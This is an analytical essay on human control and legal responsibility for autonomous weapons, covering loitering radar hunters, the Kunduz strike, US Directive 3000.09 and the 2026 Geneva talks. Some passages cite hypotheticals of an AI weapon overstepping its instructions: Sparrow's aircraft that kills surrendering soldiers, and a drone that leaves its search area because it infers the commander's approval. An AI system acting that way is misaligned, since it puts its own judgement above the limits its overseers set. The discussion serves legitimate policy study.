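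A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm is a reason for stricter control. The radar hunter is offensive, loiters and looks for targets that nobody has individually chosen, so a human would have to choose each radar. Even at a site that planners had selected, an operator would normally have to confirm the attack, and the aircraft would have to break off if it lost its link. Amoroso and Tamburrini are particularly worried about the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli Harpy that can search for up to nine hours. If protected vehicles enter the danger area at an average rate of 0.1 per hour, the chance that at least one enters during a nine-hour search is 59 per cent.

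Amoroso and Tamburrini have become slightly more flexible about weapons that attack without live control. The summary in their 2019 paper, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, ruled out such weapons altogether. Their 2021 article makes an exception if the limits on space and time are so tight that the targeting decisions are reliably traceable to a human. The exception covers, for example, a salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks that a human has already identified, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. It doesn't cover a Brimstone missile searching for any tank in an area marked on a map, although they call this a borderline case.

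This is better than always requiring live control or generally trusting planning, because it accounts for how much can change before the strike. But the default rule is probably too strict for a half-hour flight over a thoroughly searched desert. The scheme also depends on states agreeing on every exception, and it doesn't specify how tight the limits must be for a weapon to operate without a link.

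### Ukrainian and Russian drones that lose their link

The war in Ukraine has made this a practical question for much smaller weapons. Both armies have used attack drones with terminal guidance, which lets a drone finish its attack after jamming or the terrain has cut its link to the pilot. The pilot flies the drone by video and marks a target on the screen. Software then follows that object in the camera image and steers the drone into it.

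Nobody can call the drone back once the link is lost, but a human chose a particular vehicle and saw its surroundings moments earlier. Amoroso and Tamburrini's highest level of human control includes munitions that lock onto a target preselected by a human. If the drone is 500 metres from the target when the link is lost and flies at 25 metres per second, it hits 20 seconds later. At the rate used above, the chance that a protected vehicle enters the danger area in that time is about 0.06 per cent.

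The pilot's decision no longer covers the attack if the drone's software loses the marked vehicle behind smoke and locks onto another one. Designers can prevent this by making the drone break off or crash in a safe place when it loses its target. If they let it search for another target instead, it becomes an autonomous weapon in the middle of the attack.

The Russian V2U loitering weapon can reportedly choose its own targets without a pilot marking them. Human control over such an attack depends on the limits the weapon's users set before launch and on whether the software keeps to them.

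## Who is responsible when control is shared among many people?

When planners set a weapon's limits and engineers write the software meant to enforce them, several people share control over each strike. Supporters of this arrangement think each person involved bears part of the responsibility. Critics fear that responsibility is divided among so many people that nobody has to answer for a wrong strike.

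Much of this dispute comes from confusing contributing to a strike, being able to prevent it and being answerable for it. People contribute to a strike if they help cause it. They could have prevented it if they had the knowledge, authority and time to do so. They are answerable for it if others may rightly demand an explanation from them and, if it is bad, blame them, punish them or make them pay compensation.

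### A wrong strike with nobody at fault

Suppose the radar hunter searches an area with ten civilian transmitters. It uses the strict threshold, at which its software mistakes 0.2 per cent of such transmitters for military radars. The programmer has tested that figure and reported it accurately. The planner has found all ten transmitters but can't exclude them from the search area, because the military radar moves among them. The planner calculates a 2 per cent chance of a wrong attack. The commander accepts this risk because the radar guides missiles that threaten a city and no better weapon is available. The operator enters the settings correctly and launches the aircraft. It dives on a weather station and kills two technicians.

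| Person | Contribution | Could they have prevented it? | What they must answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Set the threshold | Only by making the aircraft miss more radars | Whether the reported error rate was accurate |
| Planner | Set the area and hours | Only by advising against the mission | Whether the search for civilian transmitters was thorough |
| Commander | Ordered the launch | Yes, by not launching | Whether the risk was acceptable |
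| Operator | Entered the settings and launched | Only by refusing an apparently lawful order | Whether the settings matched the order |

All four contributed, and each may be able to justify what they did. But 50 such missions would produce one wrong attack on average, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Whoever approved the weapon for regular use accepted that it would probably hit a civilian site, and must answer for that policy even if every mission was reasonable.

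In a variation of this example, the programmer knows that the software often confuses one old type of weather radar with a military radar, and mentions this in an appendix to the manual. The planner knows that a radar of this type stands in the area but hasn't read the appendix. The commander assumes somebody has checked. Any of the three could have prevented the strike by asking one question, but none knew enough to foresee it.

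### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have worried more about a threat to responsibility that comes from the machine. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over the responsibility.
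3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it follows, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over its actions to be responsible for them.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and that mistakes are part of how it learns and not a defect, because it works by trial and error. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and keeping them would leave society with the responsibility gap.

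This argument doesn't apply to a radar-hunting weapon with a fixed signal library, because the weapon doesn't learn in flight. Even for a weapon that does, the argument's last step goes too far. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will attack may still know that it is unpredictable, and can decide not to launch it. The commander therefore controls whether civilians face the risk, even if nobody controls the particular strike.

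In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) uses the gap to argue against using such weapons. He imagines an aircraft with advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can fairly be responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers, and they couldn't foresee what the machine would learn.
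3. The more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves. Militaries could decide that the commanding officer takes the blame, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair. He accepts that the argument doesn't apply to weapons that only go astray sometimes. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and the same would be true of an officer who launches the radar hunter.

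Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the third step. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. Simpson and Müller argue that it is negligent to give weapons to anyone who isn't competent to use them, and that whoever does so is responsible for the results. This is a good reply to Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers, if the commander knew that the aircraft might do such a thing. It doesn't settle the case of the weather station, where the commander sent a well-tested weapon on a justified mission.

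Simpson and Müller separate responsibility from blame in such cases. If a properly built bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault. If the acceptable limit for a drug is one patient in 1,000 suffering hallucinations, only results from many patients, not a single case, can show whether the drug meets it. The company is responsible for the harm because it knowingly sells a risky product, but it isn't necessarily to blame.

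Similarly, no one can tell from one wrong attack whether the radar hunter's error rate is 0.2 per cent. The important decision was how many errors to accept, and Simpson and Müller want public authorities to regulate it. They think the main moral question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. Fairness is harder to establish for a weapon than for a drug, since patients usually hope to benefit from the risk they take, while the technicians at the weather station neither agreed to the risk nor gained from it.

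### Many hands

Organisations can lose track of responsibility without any machine. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. It also works as an argument:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion.
2. In a large organisation, many people each contribute a little and know only part of what is happening.
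3. Each can say that someone else would have done the same, that they didn't know, or that they had no choice.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, doesn't accept that shared action leaves a shortfall in individual responsibility, because most of the excuses people give are bad. If "someone else would have done it" excused one person, it would excuse all the others in turn. Ignorance doesn't excuse people who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they couldn't foresee the particular mistake. "I had no choice" usually means that the available choices were unpleasant. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also consider the conclusion that there is a shortfall hasty.

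This works well for the unread appendix. The planner should have read it, the programmer should have put the warning where planners would see it, and the commander should have asked. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly thinks that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem. But Thompson concedes that the individual faults can add up to much less than the harm. If three people each make a small mistake and two people die as a result, the three don't seem to deserve, even together, as much blame as one person who caused the deaths deliberately.

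### What criminal law requires

Fewer people can be held criminally liable than can be morally blamed. War crimes must be "willful", which Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* means that a prosecutor has to prove either intent or recklessness, depending on the crime. People are reckless when they knowingly take a serious risk without justification. According to Crootof, autonomous weapons may do things that look like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship, without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly.

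A commander would be at least reckless to send the radar hunter over an area with 1,000 civilian transmitters, using the loose threshold and knowing that about four in five attacks would be wrong. The commander who accepted a 2 per cent risk to protect a city would not be reckless. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, normally requires more than recklessness for a conviction: the person must have acted with intent and knowledge.

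Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that they didn't order. Under the Rome Statute's version of command responsibility, a prosecutor must show that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly
- the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop it, or to refer it to the authorities.

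This doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. A weapon can't commit one because it has no guilty mind, so the commander isn't liable under this doctrine for the strike on the weather station. The doctrine would apply if an operator deliberately redrew the search area to include a hospital and the commander ignored it. A commander who ignores reports of wrong strikes and keeps launching the same weapon may eventually be guilty of their own crime, because the next launch could be reckless.

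The programmer is harder to convict of a war crime. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone who set a threshold years before the war intended an unlawful attack or recklessly accepted one. To convict the programmer as an accomplice, the prosecutor would normally have to prove that someone else committed the crime and that the programmer knowingly helped. Command responsibility doesn't apply, because the programmer commands nobody in the field. A programmer who falsified test results might face charges under national law, but probably for something other than a war crime.

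Human Rights Watch (2015) concludes that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for fully autonomous weapons. It wants personal accountability because punishment deters later crimes, shows victims that somebody has been condemned for their suffering, and helps avoid collective blame. Crootof agrees that criminal law leaves a gap but doesn't want to fill it by convicting people who acted neither intentionally nor recklessly. That seems right, because convicting a careful commander would satisfy the demand for someone to blame but give other commanders no reason to behave differently.

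### State responsibility and war torts

A state can be responsible for a strike even if no court convicts anyone. International law makes states responsible for violations of the law of war by their armed forces, and requires them to make reparation. Victims' families would not have to find out whether a planner or a programmer made the mistake.

The families would still face two obstacles. They would have to show that the state broke a rule, and it may not have if its personnel took all feasible precautions. They would also need somewhere to bring the claim. National courts usually grant foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war, and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states.

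Crootof proposes borrowing from tort law, under which people who wrongfully harm others must compensate them even if they committed no crime. Modern tort law developed in response to the Industrial Revolution, and Crootof thinks autonomous weapons could similarly lead to international "war torts", which would make states liable for serious violations of the law of war that nobody intended. She means this to complement criminal law, which would still deal with people who use the weapons criminally.

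War torts would make the state, which decides how much testing to pay for, pay compensation for wrong strikes. If each wrong strike cost $10 million and one occurred in every 50 missions, the expected cost would be $200,000 per mission, and software that halved the error rate would save $100,000 per mission. However, a rich state might treat compensation as the price of using a bad weapon. States would also have to agree to the scheme, and those most likely to use autonomous weapons have the least reason to agree.

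### The strike on the Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship destroyed a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in the Afghan city of Kunduz. People flew the aircraft, identified the target and approved the attack, so no autonomous weapon was involved. *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, 2016) and *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016), which covers a press briefing, describe a long series of errors.

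1. The hospital had been on the military's no-strike list for almost a year, and at least 35 people had received its coordinates by email.
2. The gunship took off 69 minutes early to support troops under pressure, so its crew missed the usual briefing. A headquarters emailed them the hospital's location but didn't check that it had arrived. The aircraft's satellite radio failed on the way.
3. Somebody fired a missile at the gunship, and the crew moved several miles away, where their sensors were less precise. When they plotted the coordinates of the intended target, they found an open field.
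4. They looked for a building nearby and found the hospital. An air controller on the ground, who couldn't see it, took 15 seconds to confirm that it was the target.
5. The crew later entered the coordinates again and found the right compound. They asked for a description, but it was so vague that it also fitted the hospital, and they returned to their first choice.
6. The controller declared the nine people whom the crew had seen there hostile. The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes without seeing a hostile act.
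7. One minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters, where nobody plotted them.

In the airstrike on the Doctors Without Borders (MSF) trauma center in Kunduz, Afghanistan, the crew fired 211 rounds in 30 minutes. Hospital staff began alerting the military after 11 minutes, but commands took almost 20 more minutes to realise what was happening. The investigation counted 30 deaths, and Doctors Without Borders later raised the figure to 42, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

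The investigators blamed "leadership failures at many levels". They found that the ground commander and the aircraft commander each had a duty to know that the site was protected, and the means to find out. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, approved these findings but rejected others as unrelated to the strike's "proximate cause". This is a risky way to investigate shared control, because planners and headquarters usually fail some steps before the final act. Campbell's recommendations did address procedures, however. One was that a headquarters that keeps the authority to approve operations should also accept the risk, instead of passing it down to its units.

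U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) reports that 16 service members faced possible discipline. The measures included removal from command, reprimands and retraining. According to The Recorder (2016), those disciplined included a two-star general, but nobody faced a court martial. The military did make condolence payments to more than 170 people and families, and it approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

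It explained that some personnel had broken the law of war but that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. Doctors Without Borders replied that a grave breach of that law does not have to be intentional. If Crootof is right that recklessness can be enough for some war crimes, the lack of intent did not rule them out. A prosecutor would have had to establish what each commander knew about the risk and why they took it.

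Kunduz is strong evidence that adding people to a process doesn't necessarily add control. It is weaker evidence that sharing control makes responsibility disappear. Investigators could reconstruct most of the errors and identify people who had made them, largely because the aircraft had recorded video and radio traffic.

### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also end up with the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares some operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they could do little to prevent, and this protects the technology's reputation.

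After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, early newspaper reports blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no instrument that directly showed the level of the cooling water, and the instrument they relied on instead misled them. Managers had also failed to repair a recurring fault in the pipes and had directed workers to cut corners when testing valves. Elish also discusses the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company.

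A rule that a human must approve or supervise every attack could create the same problem. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve each target, or a supervisor who has a few seconds to veto an attack, is easy to identify afterwards as the person who approved it or failed to stop it. The reprimand that an Army board recommended after one of the Patriot shootdowns may be an example. DiNapoli adds that people find talk of a human in the loop comforting because it suggests that someone is accountable. After Kunduz, a general was also disciplined, so the crew were not simply a crumple zone.

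### Making shared control answerable

Thompson proposes assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong. Organisations would name overseers who must monitor how they work and correct defects or recommend corrections. If the overseers neglect this duty and a disaster follows, others know whom to blame, even if many people contributed to it. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, but these can conflict because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it.

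For the radar hunter, a military could combine such an overseer with a few rules about authority and records.

- **A named owner for each decision.** One person certifies the error rate, another the search area, and another accepts the remaining risk and orders the launch. Each must understand the decision, as the tracing condition requires, and must also have the authority to refuse.
- **Confirmed handovers.** The programmer's warnings and the planner's list of civilian sites count as delivered only when the next person confirms that they have read them. At Kunduz, an unconfirmed email was worth nothing.
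- **A record of the accepted risk.** Before launch, the commander records the expected number of wrong attacks, the time of the last look at the area, and the reason for going ahead.
- **A record of the attack.** Investigators need the software version, the threshold, the signal and the score it received. The aircraft destroys itself and may have no link, so it should try to transmit these data as it dives. The military should also keep an exact copy of the software and settings, so that investigators can test how it responds to similar signals.

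The overseer would compare these records across missions. The planners expected one wrong attack in 50 missions. If there were five, the overseer should suspect the software or the planning, because the expected error rate of 0.2 per cent would produce that many only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The overseer then needs the power to ground the weapon, and any commander who launches it anyway can no longer claim ignorance.

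These records are of limited use if only the people under investigation can read them. At Kunduz, Campbell chose the lead investigator, decided which findings to approve and disciplined most of those involved, although the strike happened under his command. He did bring in three generals from outside Afghanistan to investigate, but an overseer outside the chain of command would be better placed to examine decisions like his.

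## What governments and treaty talks require humans to control

Governments have argued for more than a decade about what to require of every military that uses autonomous weapons, and policies and proposals differ on what humans must control. American policy calls for human judgement over "the use of force". A draft from the UN talks in Geneva calls for human control over the "use and effects" of autonomous weapons, and the Red Cross also wants to limit what these weapons may attack. None of these texts requires a human to approve each attack.

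### The American directive

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. In the 2023 version, the Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Because the rule covers commanders as well as operators, the judgment may come when a commander orders a launch, hours before the weapon strikes.

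The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Autonomous weapons include the operator-supervised ones discussed earlier.

A radar hunter with orders to attack any radar of a certain type in a province is therefore autonomous. The same aircraft could count as semi-autonomous if an operator selected one radar and the crew planned the flight so that the receiver would probably pick up only that one. This classification depends on whether a human chose the particular target, so the directive also classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, even if nobody can recall them.

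Semi-autonomous weapons need no special review. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The exceptions include supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects, not people. The radar hunter is an offensive weapon, so it would need both approvals.

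Before development, the officials must verify, among other things, that:

- the design allows appropriate human judgement
- the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its users intend, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator for further input
- the design and the planned use take account of risks to people and objects that aren't targets.

Before the military fields the weapon, the officials also check that testers have tried it in realistic conditions, operators have adequate training, and engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The officials must review the weapon again if the military later changes its software, targets or surroundings so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Switching the radar hunter from its strict threshold to its loose one ought to count as such a change, but the directive lets the department decide which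 changes are substantial.

### Why the directive doesn't require a human in the loop

The directive defines a class of weapons that attack without further operator input and explains how to get them approved. It doesn't ban any of them or require live supervision of every weapon that passes review. An approved radar-hunting weapon could search for six hours without a link to an operator if officials thought the commander's launch decision and the limits on the mission gave enough human judgement.

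One of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, might make this harder because it calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Without a link to an operator, an AI-based weapon that hunts radars would have to detect its own misbehaviour and shut itself down. If it had misclassified a weather station with high confidence, nothing would trigger the shutdown.

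A gun that defends a ship and an aircraft that searches a province need different kinds of control, and the American standard of "appropriate levels" is vague enough to allow both. Amoroso and Tamburrini also vary the required control with the mission, but they start from a strict default and would make states justify exceptions. The American standard has no such default, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular weapon falls short of it.

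The directive also allows for some wrong attacks. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking. This is reasonable, because no weapon is free of error, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable error rate.

Systems that aren't weapons fall outside the directive altogether. Software that only proposes targets would therefore not need the two approvals.

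### A rewrite in 90 days

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update its policy on autonomous weapons.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to object to the hurry (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He quoted the memorandum's aim of eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and feared that a quick rewrite would shorten testing or reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. He asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops, and whether the Pentagon unit responsible for autonomous warfare had staff working to prevent civilian harm.

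He also argued on strategic grounds that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into attacking allied troops or local civilians, in the hope that the host country would then close its bases or airspace to American forces. Even a commander who cared only about winning would have reason to worry about this. The argument mainly supports good design and testing, because an operator might not notice the manipulation in time.

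The 90 days ended on 3 September. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued a new directive, so the 2023 version may still be in force. The Senate committee's draft rules on testing and records, as Liang described them, wouldn't require human approval of each attack either.

### Doctrine for AI that initiates actions

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. The doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack, much as NATO's does for the alliance. Bloomberg saw the new version and described it in a story that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

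A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts today's "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, with systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This would be a move from human approval to supervision, and perhaps to full autonomy. Because the doctrine covers the whole targeting process, AI could also initiate steps long before an attack, such as proposing a target.

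The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law whatever tools they use. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any. The Pentagon hasn't published the new version, so outsiders can't see how the quoted passages fit together.

A chapter about the future doesn't authorise any particular weapon, and an autonomous weapon would still have to go through the directive's review. The larger change may come from software that doesn't fire weapons itself. If a program proposes a target, matches it with a weapon and gives a commander seconds to object, the weapon could be an ordinary guided bomb that needs no special review.

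A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing the present. But Phalanx and Patriot have automatic modes in which they select and attack targets, so the statement can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes them.

### How the Geneva talks defined the weapons

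Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In 2023 the parties asked their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador. It worked by consensus, so its wording had to suit both governments that wanted a treaty and those that didn't.

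The December 2025 version of the group's running draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a human has set the parameters of the target, so careful mission planning doesn't exclude the radar hunter.

On 4 September 2026, before the group adopted its final report, the chair put two understandings of the definition on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. First, the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on what it was designed to do. Second, it covers a weapon that makes its own choice within a category of targets. The chair distinguished such a category from a specific group of targets, for example a formation that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified.

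This is close to the American distinction between specific groups and general types of target, but the two definitions can give different results. For example, an army might own a radar-hunting weapon that could search a province, but intend to use it only against radars that staff have already selected. Under the American directive, which relies heavily on intended use, the weapon could be semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests that it might still count as autonomous in Geneva. Two governments could endorse the Geneva definition and disagree about whether it covers their own weapons.

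The definition covers weapons that attack without human intervention, so requiring a human to approve every attack would amount to banning them. People who want that requirement therefore need the text to prohibit these weapons, but the December draft prohibited only weapons and uses that would break the law of war.

### Can control be indirect?

In 2025 the chair put the main dispute to the delegates in almost the same terms scholars use. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, the chair asked whether the law always requires human judgement and control at the stages where a weapon selects and engages a target. The alternative was that people could sometimes exercise it more indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects anything. The chair also asked what circumstances should determine how much control is necessary,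 and when.

The December draft doesn't answer directly. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the weapons' use and effects within international law. "Meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase, does not appear in it. States should take five kinds of measure:

1. Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
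2. Make sure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
3. Prevent the weapon from significantly changing the parameters of its mission without human intervention.
4. Make sure that the weapon can be switched off in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
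5. Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

A state could do all of this without a communications link to the weapon. Humans can make their assessment before launch, as long as they consider the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets. Planners can set the limits, and engineers can make the aircraft disarm itself after six hours. The draft also allows for several "engagements" within those limits, which implies that one human decision can cover more than one strike.

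The draft is stricter about machines that go beyond their instructions. If a radar-hunting weapon left its search area because it inferred that the commander would approve, it would probably be changing its mission parameters. The draft therefore conflicts with the proposal by Hepworth and colleagues to let machines interpret a commander's intent, although the word "significantly" leaves some room for it.

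The draft prohibits using a weapon whose effects in attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires, but it doesn't specify whether knowing the probability of an effect counts as anticipating it. In the earlier example, a protected vehicle had a 45 per cent chance of entering the danger area during a six-hour flight. A commander who knows that figure still doesn't know whether there will be a bus beside the radar. If knowing the probability is enough, whether the commander may launch depends on the law's limits on civilian harm. If the commander has to know the actual situation at the time of the strike, the draft rules out the long flight. The draft also sets no maximum for the duration or the area.

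### Judgement before control, or control before judgement?

By the group's last session, states were disputing the order of the words. Britain argued for "control and human judgment" on the opening day, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It reasoned that only humans exercise judgement, while states put measures of control over their weapons in place. On this view, a boundary that engineers programmed into the radar hunter could count as control even if no human controls the weapon during its flight.

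The African states in the convention wanted human judgement to come before control and inform it, so that decisions about force remained subject to "meaningful human involvement". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that campaigners asked the next day for the word "human" to apply to both judgement and control. This would make it harder to claim that a purely technical limit is enough.

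Britain's word order seems to have prevailed. Turkey referred to "control and human judgment" throughout the text just before the group adopted it, and the chair later used the same phrase. Yet Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the result as affirming "human control and judgment". All sides could probably accept the sentence because each can find its own position in it.

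Turkey also stated for the record that the references to control and judgement create no legal standards beyond the existing law of war, and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It thought the text allowed autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. This interpretation clearly answers the chair's 2025 question, and under it the radar hunter could operate without a link. But it is only one government's interpretation, and other states did not have to accept or reject it before joining the consensus.

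Russia wanted to leave states even more choice. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it called human control an important means of complying with the law but thought states should decide on its "specific forms and methods". It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons had big advantages. A state that holds this view can endorse human control and still choose approval, supervision or planning.

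### What the final report lost

The group officially adopted its report on 4 September, but the chair had proposed stopping the clock, and Human Rights Watch reported that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The last-minute bargaining changed the substance of the text as well as its word order.

According to Human Rights Watch, the final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, rather than international law as a whole. The chair described the scope as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could be wider because human rights law can also apply during a war, so it is open to interpretation which law human control is supposed to serve.

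These changes weaken control through design more than they weaken the other kinds of control, although the limits planners set also depend on a reliable aircraft. The Red Cross had called the requirements of predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control. The chair's summary keeps part of them, since it mentions measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life and a requirement that people be able to understand its use and expected effects.

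Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The chair had removed one of the paragraphs the day before the text was adopted without a vote. In the December draft, that paragraph committed states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures. It would have applied years before any attack, when a government can still decide not to build the weapon. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He left the matter for possible negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the loss.

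Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. The United States' own directive requires realistic testing, reliability and technology that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. But the American delegation said on 3 September that its main concern was to state legal principles accurately and to mark clearly what was not a legal principle. A government can thus require reliability of its own weapons as policy, which it can change in 90 days, and still refuse to call it an international obligation.

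### The Red Cross's limits on targets

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The second would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars.

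The reason for the second proposal is that some objects are military targets only temporarily. A civilian bus is a military target while it carries soldiers, but not once it returns to its normal route. If an autonomous weapon is programmed to attack that type of bus, the target may have lost its military status before the strike. A military radar is much less likely to become a civilian object during the weapon's six-hour flight, so a decision about its status stays valid for longer.

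This is a good answer to one part of the problem of deciding in advance. It doesn't deal with the block of flats beside the radar, or with a weather station that the software mistakes for a radar. For those cases, the ICRC relies on testing and on other limits, such as limits on area and duration.

The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also warns that police forces or criminals could acquire such weapons. Sri Lanka supported an unconditional ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The Holy See wanted that ban and a second one on autonomous weapons whose use can be expected to kill civilians incidentally. The law of war permits incidental civilian deaths that aren't excessive, so the second ban would hold autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than other weapons.

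### The radar hunter under each text

All of these texts would let an army use the radar hunter with a human who approves each attack or a supervisor who can stop it, as long as the attacks were otherwise lawful. They differ more on letting it search for six hours without a communications link.

| Text or position | What humans must control | Could the aircraft search without a link? |
|---|---|---|
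| DoD directive, 2023 | The use of force, at a level the department finds appropriate | Yes, if senior officials approve the weapon before development and before fielding |
| GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | The weapon's use and effects | Yes, if people can anticipate and limit the effects and the aircraft can disarm itself |
| Final GGE report, September 2026 | Compliance with the law, through "control and human judgment" | Probably, but states interpret the phrase differently |
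| ICRC additions, August 2026 | Also which kinds of target the weapon may attack | Yes as far as the target is concerned, subject to the draft's other limits |
| Russia's position | Whatever the state using the weapon decides | Yes, if that state chooses |

The answers change if the aircraft attacks people instead of radars. The ICRC's additions would ban it. The American directive would still require the senior review, even for a supervised weapon defending a base, because the exemption for such weapons covers only attacks on objects. The December draft has no special rule against targeting people, although its restriction to "military objects" could be read as ruling them out as targets. Governments therefore disagree more about what an autonomous weapon may attack than one would expect from the debate over human control.

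The texts all favor control through planning, mostly by limiting the mission. This doesn't show that planning is the best kind of control, because the Geneva wording needed the agreement of governments that own or want autonomous weapons. A rule requiring human approval of each attack would have stopped them from using those weapons autonomously.

### Two more years

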